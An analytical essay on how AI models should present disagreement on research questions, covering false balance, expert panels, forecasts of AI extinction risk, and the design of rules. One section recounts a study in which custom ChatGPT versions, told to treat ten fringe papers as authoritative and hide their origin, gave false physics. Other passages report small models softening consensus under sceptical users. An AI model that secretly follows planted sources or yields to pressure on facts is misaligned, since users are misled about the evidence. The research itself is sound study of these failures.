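When a model describes a whole group in one answer, it may instead give rare answers too much weight. Giarimpampa and colleagues also had models simulate all 20 practitioners from an earlier survey at once. The models roughly matched the distribution of answers but overrepresented the rare ones. With only 20 practitioners, some of this difference could be chance, though Liu and colleagues found the same tendency.

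So a model may understate experts' disagreement when it role-plays them one at a time and overstate it when it describes them as a group. In another test, models estimated the results of yearly surveys of security staff from 2017 to 2025, but their estimates did not follow the year-to-year changes in the real answers.

A direct test would ask a model about each of the 885 economic propositions as an open question, without assigning a role or listing options. A program could then measure how many of the positions held by, for example, at least a tenth of the economists the answer covers, and compare any percentages in the answer with the panel's published votes. None of these studies runs this test, and none includes the strongest models of late 2026.

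## When does presenting several views become false balance?

Presenting several positions becomes false balance when it makes them look more equally supported than the evidence warrants. This can happen on open questions as well as settled ones. If the evidence favours hypothesis A over hypothesis B by nine to one, both may belong in the Overton window, but listing them without saying that A is much better supported can still mislead.

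Hedging can have the same effect without any list. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot how vaccines cause autism. A bad answer mentions various theories, says that researchers have looked at timing and ingredients, and calls the picture complex and "still debated". A good answer explains that scientists strongly reject the link and that a journal retracted the original study for fraud. The bad answer is correct that researchers have looked at timing and ingredients, but it omits their conclusions.

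### Why a list suggests similar support

In 2018, BBC Radio Cambridgeshire invited a Green Party campaigner to debate a climate change denier on the question "Is climate change real?" *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance* (Terzian, 2025) uses the broadcast to explain how this format misleads people. Listeners know that the BBC chooses its guests, so an invitation suggests that a guest's view is credible. When two seemingly credible guests disagree, listeners may conclude that the evidence has not settled the question. Listeners also expect speakers to mention only what is relevant, so they may take the mention of a denial as a sign that it deserves attention.

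Terzian argues that it can be rational for most listeners to draw this false conclusion, because they cannot check the climate science themselves. Even if a rebuttal shows that the guest's arguments are bad, it may not fully undo the damage, because listeners still know that the BBC thought the guest worth inviting.

The same reasoning applies to an AI model, perhaps more strongly. An Overton-pluralistic model is supposed to include only reasonable answers, so a user who knows this can take the inclusion of a position as a sign that it is reasonable. On an open question, every position listed may be reasonable, but readers can still misjudge how much support each one has.

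In *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) tested whether exact figures prevent this. Each of the 393 participants read one of four economic statements and a table showing how a panel of economists had voted on it. (Gürdal and Torul later compared the same panel with 15 AI models.) The economists were nearly unanimous on two of the statements. For example, 93% agreed and 2% disagreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars. They were divided on the other two, including one about the minimum wage, with which 38% agreed and 36% disagreed.

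Some participants also read a short comment from an economist on each side. The comments made economists seem less united on the near-unanimous statements but had little effect on how united they seemed on the divisive ones. They also made participants less likely to think economists agreed enough on the near-unanimous statements to guide government policy. Participants perceived about the same level of agreement whether they saw the table before or after the comments.

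The effects were modest. In three similar experiments with film reviews, showing participants the most positive and most negative excerpts made it harder for them to tell acclaimed films from mediocre ones, even though they all saw a count of the reviews. The effect was 0.29 and 0.35 standard deviations in two experiments, and 0.59 in the third, where participants had to rate each excerpt and so presumably read it more carefully. Showing two excerpts from typical reviews had no clear effect.

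This complicates pluralistic answers. A researcher needs the argument for each position, but an answer that gives each side a well-argued paragraph is much like Koehler's pairs of comments.

### Newspapers and global warming

The best-known example of false balance is press coverage of global warming. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, studied news stories from 1988 to 2002 in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Los Angeles Times* and *Wall Street Journal*. They sampled about every sixth story, 636 in all, and classified the 340 that dealt with whether humans contribute to warming.

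| Treatment of the human contribution | Share of stories |
|---|---|
| Roughly equal attention to both sides | 52.6% |
| Both sides, with the emphasis on a human contribution | 35.3% |
| Both sides, with the emphasis on doubt | 6.2% |
| Only the case for a human contribution | 5.9% |

Boykoff and Boykoff judged that 35.3% of the stories came closest to the scientific view. Those stories also mentioned the sceptics, so false balance came from how much weight a story gave the sceptics.

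The figure of 52.6% may overstate the problem in the early years. Boykoff and Boykoff took the scientific view mainly from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The IPCC report they cite for a "discernible" human effect on the climate dates from 1996, so equal attention was easier to defend in 1990 than in 2002.

They also examined 367 stories about what to do, and 78.2% gave roughly equal attention to options ranging from voluntary and cautious to mandatory and urgent. They count this as bias too, because they hold that scientists had agreed mandatory action was needed. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) accepts that the press had a problem with false balance, but objects that the study conflates scientific findings with what people ought to do. The objection seems right. Scientists can estimate how much the climate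 will warm, but how much to spend on preventing it also depends on values, so a wide range of views is appropriate on that question. A model that gets both questions in one prompt should answer them separately.

While Boykoff and Boykoff studied articles, Imundo and Rapp (2021) ran three experiments on how people respond to contrarian statements about climate change. The statements lowered participants' estimates of how far experts agree, whether they were presented alone or with a climate scientist's evidence-based argument. The contrarian's expertise made no difference, so labeling a position as coming from outside the field may not be enough for a model to prevent this.

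### Manufactured doubt

Some organisations benefit when the public thinks a question is open. In 1998 the press obtained a draft plan by opponents of action on global warming, who came from big oil companies, trade associations and conservative policy groups. As Boykoff and Boykoff recount, the group wanted to recruit scientists who shared the industry's views and train them in public relations, and it proposed a media budget of $600,000. It planned to measure its success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science.

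If a model had to include every position that somebody defends, such a campaign would need only a handful of spokespeople to get its position into every answer, next to theories with decades of evidence behind them. OvertonBench's unweighted score creates a similar incentive, since it doesn't account for how many people hold each view. The popularity test in Sorensen and colleagues' definition is harder to exploit, but a position with no evidence would still pass if a campaign persuaded a significant part of the public.

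A rule for excluding positions would help, though someone has to decide what it excludes. Reporting how much support each position has also makes campaigning for a fringe view less rewarding, because a model could add that very few climate scientists hold it. But campaigners can try to inflate a view's apparent support. One petition suggested that thousands of scientists rejected human-caused climate change. PsyPost's *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model* calls the petition fabricated and describes experiments that used it to weaken people's belief in a scientific consensus. A model should therefore check who the supporters are, whether they work in the relevant field, and what evidence they have.

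### False balance in chatbots' answers

In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked five popular chatbots 50 health questions each, on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the researchers scored the answers for accuracy and completeness, paying particular attention to false balance between scientific and unscientific claims. They classed an answer as problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson to an ineffective treatment or to harm.

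HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026) reports that half of 250 chatbot answers were problematic, including 49 (19.6%) that were highly problematic. Forty of those 49 answered open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list. That is a bad sign for Overton pluralism, which also calls for lists, although longer answers have more room for errors of every kind.

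The overall figure combines false balance with other faults, so it doesn't show how common false balance was. Tiller and colleagues designed the questions to push chatbots towards misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the problem. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer. Companies have released much stronger models since February 2025.

A user's doubts might also push a model into false balance. Cheon (2026) tested this in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* with three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B). The models answered questions about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution from users who were neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. Cheon measured how often the 135,000 answers used phrases that asserted the consensus, hedged, or treated both sides as comparable.

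None of the models retreated from the consensus on climate change in a single exchange. Llama used assertive phrases almost three times as often with strong sceptics as with neutral users. Qwen also became somewhat more assertive, though its tone softened, and Mistral hardly changed. But counting phrases may exaggerate the shift. When a judge compared Llama's answers to the same item in pairs, it found the answer to the sceptic more assertive in only 63.6% of pairs.

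The models were less steady in other conditions. Over five turns of growing pressure, Llama became less firm about climate facts but firmer in rebutting climate myths. Qwen's answers weakened the most overall. Llama also rebutted vaccine myths slightly less firmly when the user was strongly sceptical, even in a single exchange. Cheon considers this the most consequential result, because bad answers about vaccines can do the most harm.

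Cheon also trained simple classifiers to detect the user's scepticism from each model's internal activity. The best classifiers were 100% accurate for Llama and Qwen but only 72% accurate for Mistral. Cheon concludes that Mistral looked robust because it barely represented the scepticism internally. That would fit Mistral's behaviour in the longer conversations, where it did start to react.

These results may not apply to larger models or to open questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually gave way in Vishwarupe and colleagues' conversations, but those were mostly about personal and civic matters. Models may hold firm when the consensus is strong and well documented and give way when a question is contestable. If so, they are probably more likely to give way on open research questions.

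Neither Tiller and colleagues nor Cheon told the models to give every reasonable view, so their results don't show how often an Overton-pluralistic model would produce false balance. One of Koehler's measures could test this directly. People would read a model's answer to a question on which experts have voted, then predict how 20 more experts would vote. If the real split is 18 to 2 and readers predict 13 to 7 on average, the answer creates false balance, even if every sentence in it is accurate.

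### The opposite error and what each one costs

False consensus means presenting a disputed matter as more settled than it is. An example would be telling geologists in the 1930s that their field had ruled out continental drift. Current models may be prone to this mistake. The five chatbots answered health questions confidently and with few caveats, and they refused only two of the 250. The models in Gürdal and Torul's study also chose "uncertain" less often than economists did.

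Agreement among experts can be misleading if they have copied each other. *Agenda setting and The Emperor's New Clothes* (Richardson, Davis and Keil, 2025) reports that people can detect this kind of copying, called an information cascade, by considering the order in which others spoke and their social status. An answer that says only "most experts agree" doesn't tell the reader about either the order or the status.

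How much each error harms the reader depends on what they need to do. Suppose the right credence in hypothesis A is 0.9, and a layperson has to act on either A or B. They will choose A whether the model gives the correct credence or presents A as settled, and they will be right 90% of the time. If the model makes A and B look equally likely, they can only guess, and they will be right half the time. They might also put off a decision, such as whether to get a vaccine.

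Of the two errors, only false balance harms this reader, but false consensus can harm someone who could take precautions. A patient who hears that a drug is certainly safe has no reason to watch for a side effect that is 10% likely.

For a research field, the comparison depends on how closely matched the hypotheses are. In the earlier example of 20 researchers, suppose 10 work on each hypothesis if a model makes A and B look equal, and all 20 work on A if the model presents A as settled.

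| Correct credence in A | Field's chance of success with the best split | With false balance | With false consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.979 | 0.893 | 0.979 |
| 0.90 | 0.936 | 0.893 | 0.890 |
| 0.60 | 0.895 | 0.893 | 0.593 |

If view A is almost certainly true, false balance wastes the work of half the researchers by sending them to view B, while false consensus does no harm. False consensus does severe harm when the two views are about equally likely, and false balance then does very little. The two errors do about the same harm when A has a 0.9 probability of being true.

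Researchers can also recover from false balance more easily than laypeople, who can seldom check the evidence. A cosmologist who reads an overly generous description of a theory can look up the papers and see that the evidence is weak, but can't look up a theory they have never heard of. A model therefore has more reason to include unlikely hypotheses when someone is choosing what to study than when someone is choosing a treatment.

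### Stating how much support each position has

The main remedy for both errors is to say how much evidence or expert support each position has, which journalism scholars call weight-of-evidence reporting. This helps to some extent. Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021) reports that emphasising the expert consensus reduced the influence of contrarian views in Imundo and Rapp's experiments. *The Influence of Weight-of-Evidence Strategies* (2016) also found that telling people where experts stand can reduce the uncertainty that conflicting claims create. But Koehler's participants saw exact percentages, and the opposing comments still affected their judgement.

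The way an answer conveys the weight of evidence also matters. In *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) ran three experiments in which 887 people watched mock television debates about vaccination against an invented disease. Some debates had three science advocates and three deniers, and others had five advocates and one denier. The five-to-one majority did not measurably reduce the deniers' influence, even when all the guests spoke, but a short explanation of false balance before the debate did.

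This suggests that an AI model may achieve little by giving the leading theory more space or more bullet points. It may work better to say at the start that the listed positions have very different amounts of support. However, the participants in the experiments were mostly university students, and none of them read an AI model's answer.

The IPCC has the best-developed vocabulary for describing support. Guidance that it issued to its authors in 2010 keeps several judgements apart:

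| Scale | What it describes | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence | Limited, medium, robust |
| Agreement | How far the scientific sources agree on a finding | Low, medium, high |
| Confidence | How valid the finding is, judged from evidence and agreement together | Very low to very high |
| Likelihood | The probability of an outcome | From exceptionally unlikely (0–1%) to virtually certain (99–100%) |

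Separate scales for evidence and agreement are useful for open questions because a single percentage would not distinguish high agreement on limited evidence from low agreement despite a lot of evidence. The first may be a false consensus, which a researcher might see as an opportunity. The second suggests that the dispute is about methods or concepts, so more data of the same kind may not resolve it.

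The likelihood terms are easy to misread. In IPCC reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" means at least 90%. In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) asked laypeople in 24 countries what probabilities sentences containing such terms conveyed. Their answers were typically closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they took "very likely" to mean something less likely and "very unlikely" to mean something more likely. A model that used these words to distinguish a strong theory from a weak one could therefore create some false balance by accident.

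Readers came closer to the intended meanings when the sentences gave the numerical range next to the term, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". A model can do the same when it has a sound basis for a probability. It has no such basis for most open research questions, but it can still describe the evidence and the agreement separately.

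## Who should decide which research positions count as reasonable?

Someone has to choose which positions belong in an Overton window and whose views a distributional answer reports. For research questions, specialists should probably write the list of positions, under rules that the AI developer publishes and that outsiders can challenge. Each of the obvious candidates makes serious mistakes when it decides alone.

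### What each candidate would let in

| Who decides | Lets in | Leaves out | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Views that many people have heard of | Technical hypotheses | Treats a popular misunderstanding as a serious position |
| A poll of experts | Views that specialists hold now | Neglected hypotheses worth pursuing | Repeats the field's fashions |
| The published literature | Whatever editors and reviewers accepted | Very new or unfashionable work | Keeps counting papers whose claims researchers have abandoned |
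| The AI developer | Whatever its rules allow | Views its staff don't know or think too risky | Repeats one error for every user |
| The model | Views that are common in its training text | Views that few people have written about | Mistakes frequent repetition for support |
| The user | Views the user already takes seriously | Hypotheses the user has never met | Confirms what the user believes |

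The literature contains the evidence, but using it to decide which positions are reasonable still depends on experts, because someone has to say which publications count. Physicists post new papers on a website called arXiv, and a separate site, viXra, hosts "alternative" views. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large language models eroding science understanding* that the people who post on viXra are usually qualified scientists who can write in the standard style. Mainstream physicists know which of these papers to ignore, and Collins and colleagues think they learn this through years of face-to-face contact with other specialists.

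Letting the model decide would be easy, and it would work for questions that no poll has covered. One reason for caution is that models can miss basic scientific errors. Collins and colleagues asked several models to write up an impossible discovery, in which the gravitational-wave observatory LIGO detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses with a neutron star of 10 solar masses. Neutron stars can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two of the models noticed. None noticed that LIGO could not have detected such a heavy black hole. The prompt asked for a paper, not criticism, so the test partly measured how readily the models went along with a request, and newer models would probably do better. But even a much better model would still be setting the standard used to judge its own answers.

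Users often know more about their field than the developer does, so they should be able to change the window of reasonable positions. It makes sense to show them a default list first, because they can't ask for a hypothesis they have never heard of.

The developer can't avoid the decision completely. If it defers to a poll, it has still chosen the poll.

### How likely is AI to cause human extinction?

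Forecasts of extinction from AI can depend heavily on who makes them. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which participants debated such risks for months. Some were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events over a year or two, and others were specialists in AI or other dangers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. *Existential risk from AI survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports an earlier poll of people who work on long-term risks from AI, which received 44 replies.

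| Group | Event | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists in the same tournament, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Machine-learning researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI risk specialists, 2021 | An existential catastrophe because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended | 30% |

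Only the first two rows describe the same event, and even their medians differ by a factor of eight. Bensinger's definition of a catastrophe was broader because it included futures in which humanity survives but loses most of its potential. Worried people may also have been more willing to reply.

The wording of the question also affects the answers. When Grace and colleagues asked other respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by humans' inability to control AI, the median estimate was 10%. That is higher than the median for the broader event in the table, even though a special case can't be more likely than the event that includes it.

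These forecasts are out of date because AI has advanced a great deal since 2023. They are useful for seeing how groups differ, but a model shouldn't present them as those groups' current views.

More discussion may not remove the differences. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024) describes eight weeks of discussion between 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

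An AI model that tells users "experts put the risk at 5%" has therefore made a controversial choice without disclosing it. Giving the median for each group would be better.

### Choosing the experts requires a view on the dispute

Three groups have a claim to be the relevant experts on the risk of extinction from AI. Superforecasters have a record of good predictions, machine-learning researchers know how the systems work, and risk specialists have spent the most time on the arguments. Choosing among them requires already having an opinion about that risk. Someone who thinks predictions of extinction from AI are like other dramatic predictions, most of which fail, will favour the superforecasters, while someone who thinks AI has no useful precedent will give their record less weight.

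*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas of this kind. They might worry more if they knew the arguments, in which case a poll should give more weight to people who know them. But people who find the subject implausible may not bother to study it, and then a poll of those who know the arguments would mostly measure who was attracted to them.

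An older example comes from philosophy, where most specialists in the philosophy of religion endorse theism but only about a fifth of philosophers overall do. Theists take this as a sign that the arguments for God are better than most philosophers think, while atheists reply that believers are more likely to specialize in the field.

Fazelpour and Fleisher warn of "perspectival homogenization," which occurs when a step in developing an AI system, such as deciding which experts to consult, excludes or weakens relevant disagreement. They treat it as a fault in the procedure, which developers should look for at each step without waiting for bad results. This is especially sensible for open research questions, because nobody can yet compare the results with the truth.

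Asking several panels, chosen on different principles, is one way to reduce the regress. Suppose the panels err independently, and each has a 10% chance of omitting a given serious position and a 5% chance of including a given baseless one.

| Rule for including a position | Chance of omitting the serious position | Chance of admitting the baseless one |
|---|---|---|
| One panel accepts it | 10% | 5% |
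| At least one of three panels accepts it | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| At least two of three panels accept it | 2.8% | 0.7% |

Requiring votes from two of three panels leads to fewer omissions and less junk than relying on a single panel. Accepting anything that one panel wants almost eliminates omissions but lets in more junk, which may suit a researcher looking for neglected ideas but not a patient. Real panels share teachers, data and fashions, so the gains would be smaller. The method also doesn't completely end the regress, because someone still has to choose the three principles. But a model can label each position with the panels that accepted it, so readers can see how much depends on that choice.

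### Reasonable people can hold unsupported views

The word "reasonable" has a separate meaning in political philosophy that is easy to borrow by mistake. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls calls people reasonable if they are willing to propose fair terms of cooperation and to keep to them as long as others do, and if they accept the "burdens of judgement". These are the many causes of disagreement among people who are all thinking carefully, such as complex evidence and different experiences that lead people to weigh it differently. Rawls wanted to know how citizens with different religions and moral outlooks could live under laws they could justify to each other.

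Rawls's test of reasonableness is about how people treat each other and has little to do with whether their factual beliefs are correct. A young-earth creationist who respects everyone else's rights can be reasonable in this sense, even though geology has refuted the belief. A physicist who wants to abolish elections might fail the test and still have the best theory of dark energy. Rawls treated factual questions separately, and thought that citizens arguing about basic political questions can rely on the methods and conclusions of science where these aren't controversial.

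A similar problem affects the test that *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes for controversial topics. As many people as possible on each side should approve of an answer as fairly including their perspective, and the approval rate should be the same on each side. An answer that 80% of each side approves of would pass, but one that 95% of one side and 40% of the other approve of would not.

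Stray wanted to keep AI from interfering in politics. Equal approval makes sense for that purpose, but on a factual question it can favour a worse answer. If people who believe that vaccines cause autism reject an accurate account of the evidence, a model could equalise approval by making the account vaguer. Someone also has to define the sides before applying the test, so it can't settle whether string theory belongs in an answer.

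### Tests that don't depend on a headcount

Philosophers have suggested several ways to judge dissent without counting supporters. Helen Longino looks at the community in which researchers argue. In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), she sets four conditions for effective criticism:

- The community has public venues where people can criticise research.
- Its members respond to criticism, and their beliefs change over time because of it.
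- They share some public standards for evaluating theories.
- They treat each other as having equal intellectual authority, except where real differences in knowledge justify otherwise.

A consensus deserves more trust if it formed under Longino's conditions. If geologists in the 1930s mostly ridiculed continental drift instead of answering its supporters, their agreement was weaker evidence against it than the number of geologists who agreed would suggest. The conditions are therefore useful for detecting a false consensus, but they don't directly show whether a particular hypothesis is reasonable, and every real field falls short of them to some degree.

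In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman considers how a non-expert can choose between two experts who disagree. An AI developer is in roughly that position. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what others say about their competence (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. A layperson often can't tell whether a technical argument is sound, but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other avoids them. Goldman gives extra supporters weight only if they think at least partly for themselves, so a thousand people who follow the same guru may add no further evidence.

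Track records sound like the most objective of the five, and the AI forecasts provide a test. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute compared shorter-term forecasts from the tournament it ran in 2022 with what happened. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI specialists had given 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had expected slower progress, though the specialists were less wrong, which is some reason to listen to them about how fast AI improves. But across all the subjects in the tournament, neither group was clearly more accurate, and people with better short-term forecasts were not noticeably more or less worried about extinction.

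Elizabeth Anderson offers a simpler procedure in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011). She thinks an ordinary person with a web browser can check three things about a scientist:

- **Expertise:** Does the person have training in the relevant field, and are they active in research there? A doctorate in another science counts for less.
- **Honesty:** Do they have a conflict of interest, or a history of misleading people?
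- **Epistemic responsibility:** Do they submit their work to peer review, and do they respond to refutations or just repeat the original claim?

Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner ask instead when dissent damages science. Scientists may waste time answering the same objections, or become afraid to state their conclusions, as can happen when an industry manufactures doubt. Suppose the accepted hypothesis is that a chemical causes cancer. If it is false, the manufacturer loses sales for nothing, which is a "producer risk". If it is true but regulators reject it, people get cancer, which is a "public risk". In *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt* (2015), Biddle and Leuschner argue that dissent does epistemic harm if four things are true together:

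1. Wrongly rejecting the accepted hypothesis would probably have severe consequences.
2. The dissenting research violates established standards.
3. It reduces producer risks at the expense of public risks.
4. The two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann reply, most fully in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), that no such criteria can reliably separate harmful dissent from useful dissent. Scientists disagree about which standards apply to a study and when there is good reason to break them. They also disagree about which consequences are severe, and that is partly a question of values. Attempts to suppress harmful dissent may therefore discourage useful dissent and reduce trust in science. De Melo-Martín and Intemann would rather address the reasons people distrust scientists and argue openly about the values behind policies.

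Their objection seems strongest against penalties such as censorship or loss of funding. Leaving a theory out of an AI model's answer is milder, since it doesn't stop anyone from working on the theory. But a model with very many users can still make a theory hard to find, so the objection still applies to some extent.

### Two tests applied to one dissenter

From 1987, the molecular biologist Peter Duesberg argued that HIV is harmless and does not cause AIDS. He later blamed recreational drugs and AZT, an early anti-HIV drug. President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa put Duesberg on an advisory panel in 2000, and his government delayed the use of antiretroviral drugs. Chigwedere and colleagues (2008) estimated that more than 330,000 people died because of the delays.

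Duesberg easily passes Anderson's test of expertise. He was a professor at Berkeley and a member of the US National Academy of Sciences, and he had done important work on retroviruses, the family to which HIV belongs. He does much worse on epistemic responsibility. For example, he kept making his central claim for years after a 1995 study of British haemophiliacs, some of whom had caught HIV from contaminated blood products, found that death rates rose sharply among the infected patients but not among the others. He did offer replies, and someone has to judge whether they were adequate. AIDS researchers overwhelmingly found that they were not. On Anderson's criteria, a model should probably leave his view out of a list of reasonable positions.

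Biddle and Leuschner's conditions give a different result. The consequences of wrongly rejecting HIV as the cause were severe, and many scientists would say that Duesberg's work violated accepted standards. But his case doesn't meet the third and fourth conditions. Both risks fall mainly on patients, who would take a toxic drug for nothing if HIV were harmless and would die without treatment if it causes AIDS. Duesberg's claim also threatened sales of AZT, so he was not protecting a manufacturer.

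Biddle and Leuschner claim only that dissent is harmful if it meets all four conditions. Duesberg's dissent doesn't meet them all but could still be harmful, so the conditions don't help a developer judge one of the deadliest scientific errors of recent decades. They are better suited to deciding when to look closely at research that benefits its sponsor. Anderson's criteria seem more useful for deciding which positions belong in an answer, although someone must still judge which replies are good enough.

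### Rules already in use

Wikipedia's editors have worked on this problem for more than two decades. Their policy on a neutral point of view requires articles to give each significant view "due weight", in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources, not among editors or the public. The policy includes a rule of thumb from Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales. A majority view should be easy to support with standard reference works, and it should be easy to name prominent supporters of a view held by a significant minority. A view that only a tiny minority holds generally doesn't belong in Wikipedia, even if it is true, except perhaps in an article about the view itself.

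This rule would have admitted continental drift in the 1930s, because anyone could have named du Toit as a supporter. But it would exclude a correct idea that a single unknown researcher published last month. Encyclopedia editors can wait for others to notice such an idea, but a researcher who asks a model for neglected hypotheses may want it now.

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec describing how it wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told models to describe significant views fairly, give the strongest arguments for each, and "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". On factual questions, it told them to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support and to avoid false neutrality where no valid opposing view exists.

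This instruction is close to what a research question needs, but it doesn't specify whether acceptance or evidence should count for more when the two conflict, as they did for "missing energy" in 1997. Its accompanying examples cover topics such as dog adoption, taxes and affirmative action, so they don't help much with a dispute among cosmologists.

OpenAI has since replaced that version. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 29, 2026, announced a reorganisation around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. Users can still explicitly override many of the principles.

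Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally prefer developing good values and judgement in Claude to giving it strict rules, because rules can't anticipate every situation. They want Claude to offer balanced information on contested questions, but not false balance where the evidence is clear. They also say that firm rules work better in some cases, such as when people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment. A campaign for a fringe theory would try to exploit it, so there is a good argument for a fixed rule about what gets into the Overton window, even in a system that otherwise depends on judgement.

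Governments have also tried to define neutrality. In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which told US agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them not to manipulate their answers in favour of ideological dogmas. The first principle would suit open research questions quite well if everyone agreed on which information is reliable. But the order gives "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as its example of a dogma, so the government also decided what violates neutrality. China's 2023 rules for generative AI are more direct, requiring providers to uphold "core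 socialist values" as well as to improve accuracy.

Governments fund research, regulate the industries it affects and take sides in many of the disputes. That makes them poor judges of which hypotheses are reasonable, though they could usefully require developers to disclose how they make that judgment.

### What ten papers can do

Collins and colleagues showed how easily someone who controls a model's sources can replace the range of positions it treats as reasonable. Without retraining the underlying model, GPT-5.1, they built two customised versions of ChatGPT, one for gravitational waves and one for the fine-structure constant, a number that sets the strength of electromagnetism. They gave each version ten papers from viXra and instructed it to treat them as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that would lead back to viXra. Selecting the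 papers took about ten hours per subject, and the rest of the setup took only a few more.

Two physicists then marked the answers out of ten for correctness. On the six questions about gravitational waves, ordinary ChatGPT averaged 7.9 and the fringe version 1.4. The fringe version agreed that LIGO had detected something, but described the signals as waves in the gravitational field or the quantum vacuum rather than as ripples in spacetime.

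The physicists asked whether a closed mathematical expression can represent the fine-structure constant. Their own answer was no, or at least not currently. The fringe version offered several such expressions, and both physicists gave it a zero. Its answer was pluralistic in a sense, but none of the formulas was worth including. A reader might well have trusted several competing formulas more than a single one.

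The demonstration has limits. The physicists who marked the answers had also chosen the papers and written the questions. Collins and colleagues believe that non-specialists could not tell the difference, and the non-physicists among them say they couldn't, but the study did not test ordinary readers. It is also unsurprising that a model follows instructions to trust certain documents, though it is worrying that a user would not see those instructions.

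Most of the questions had well-established answers. The clearest exception was whether a deeper law of physics explains the fine-structure constant, which the physicists answered with "we don't know yet". Ordinary ChatGPT replied that no explanation exists yet but that a deeper theory probably provides one. One physicist gave this reply 6 and the other gave it 10, the widest gap between them for any answer in the summary tables. With only two markers, the gap could easily be chance, but we would also expect it if experts find it easier to recognise a crank answer than to agree on how to describe an open question.

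Collins and colleagues anticipate the objection that viXra's authors may turn out to be right, and reply that their point still holds because someone could secretly put into a model whatever another person considers malign. A developer who used this method to favor mainstream science, by making a model ignore every minority theory, would also be hiding a choice from users.

OpenAI's rules at the time only partly addressed this. The October 2025 Model Spec let outside developers give a model a particular viewpoint, and OpenAI acknowledged that the end user might not know. OpenAI also wanted to keep third parties from introducing biases into ChatGPT itself that would undermine users' ability to form informed opinions. Yet the fringe versions gave their answers inside ChatGPT in November 2025.

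### Central rules and rules people can challenge

A developer that sets all the rules itself can apply them quickly and consistently, and organized complaints can't wear it down. But any mistake it makes affects every user, and users may have no way to notice that a position is missing.

Publishing the rules helps because, as OpenAI notes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), people can then tell whether a behaviour they dislike is a bug or intended. OpenAI has also promised never to use its own hidden instructions to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. It wants any changes users make to a model's factual stance to be explicit, so that the model doesn't drift because of hints in the conversation.

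OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, lets any employee propose changes and takes public feedback, but its own staff approve the final text. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. Some of their comments led to changes, though the company conceded that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives. A sample of the public can help a developer write rules about tone or values, but it can't help decide which theories of quantum gravity to list.

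For research questions, challenges should go to a panel of people who know the subject and don't work for the developer. Someone who thinks a list omits a serious hypothesis would submit the evidence for it, or name specialists who take it seriously, and the panel would have to publish a reply. Longino's second condition requires much the same of a scientific community. To stop organised groups from flooding the system, the panel could answer each argument once and refuse to reopen the case without new evidence. Wikipedia's editors handle objections in a similar way on articles' public discussion pages, where anyone can see who objected and why, although determined groups sometimes still get their way.

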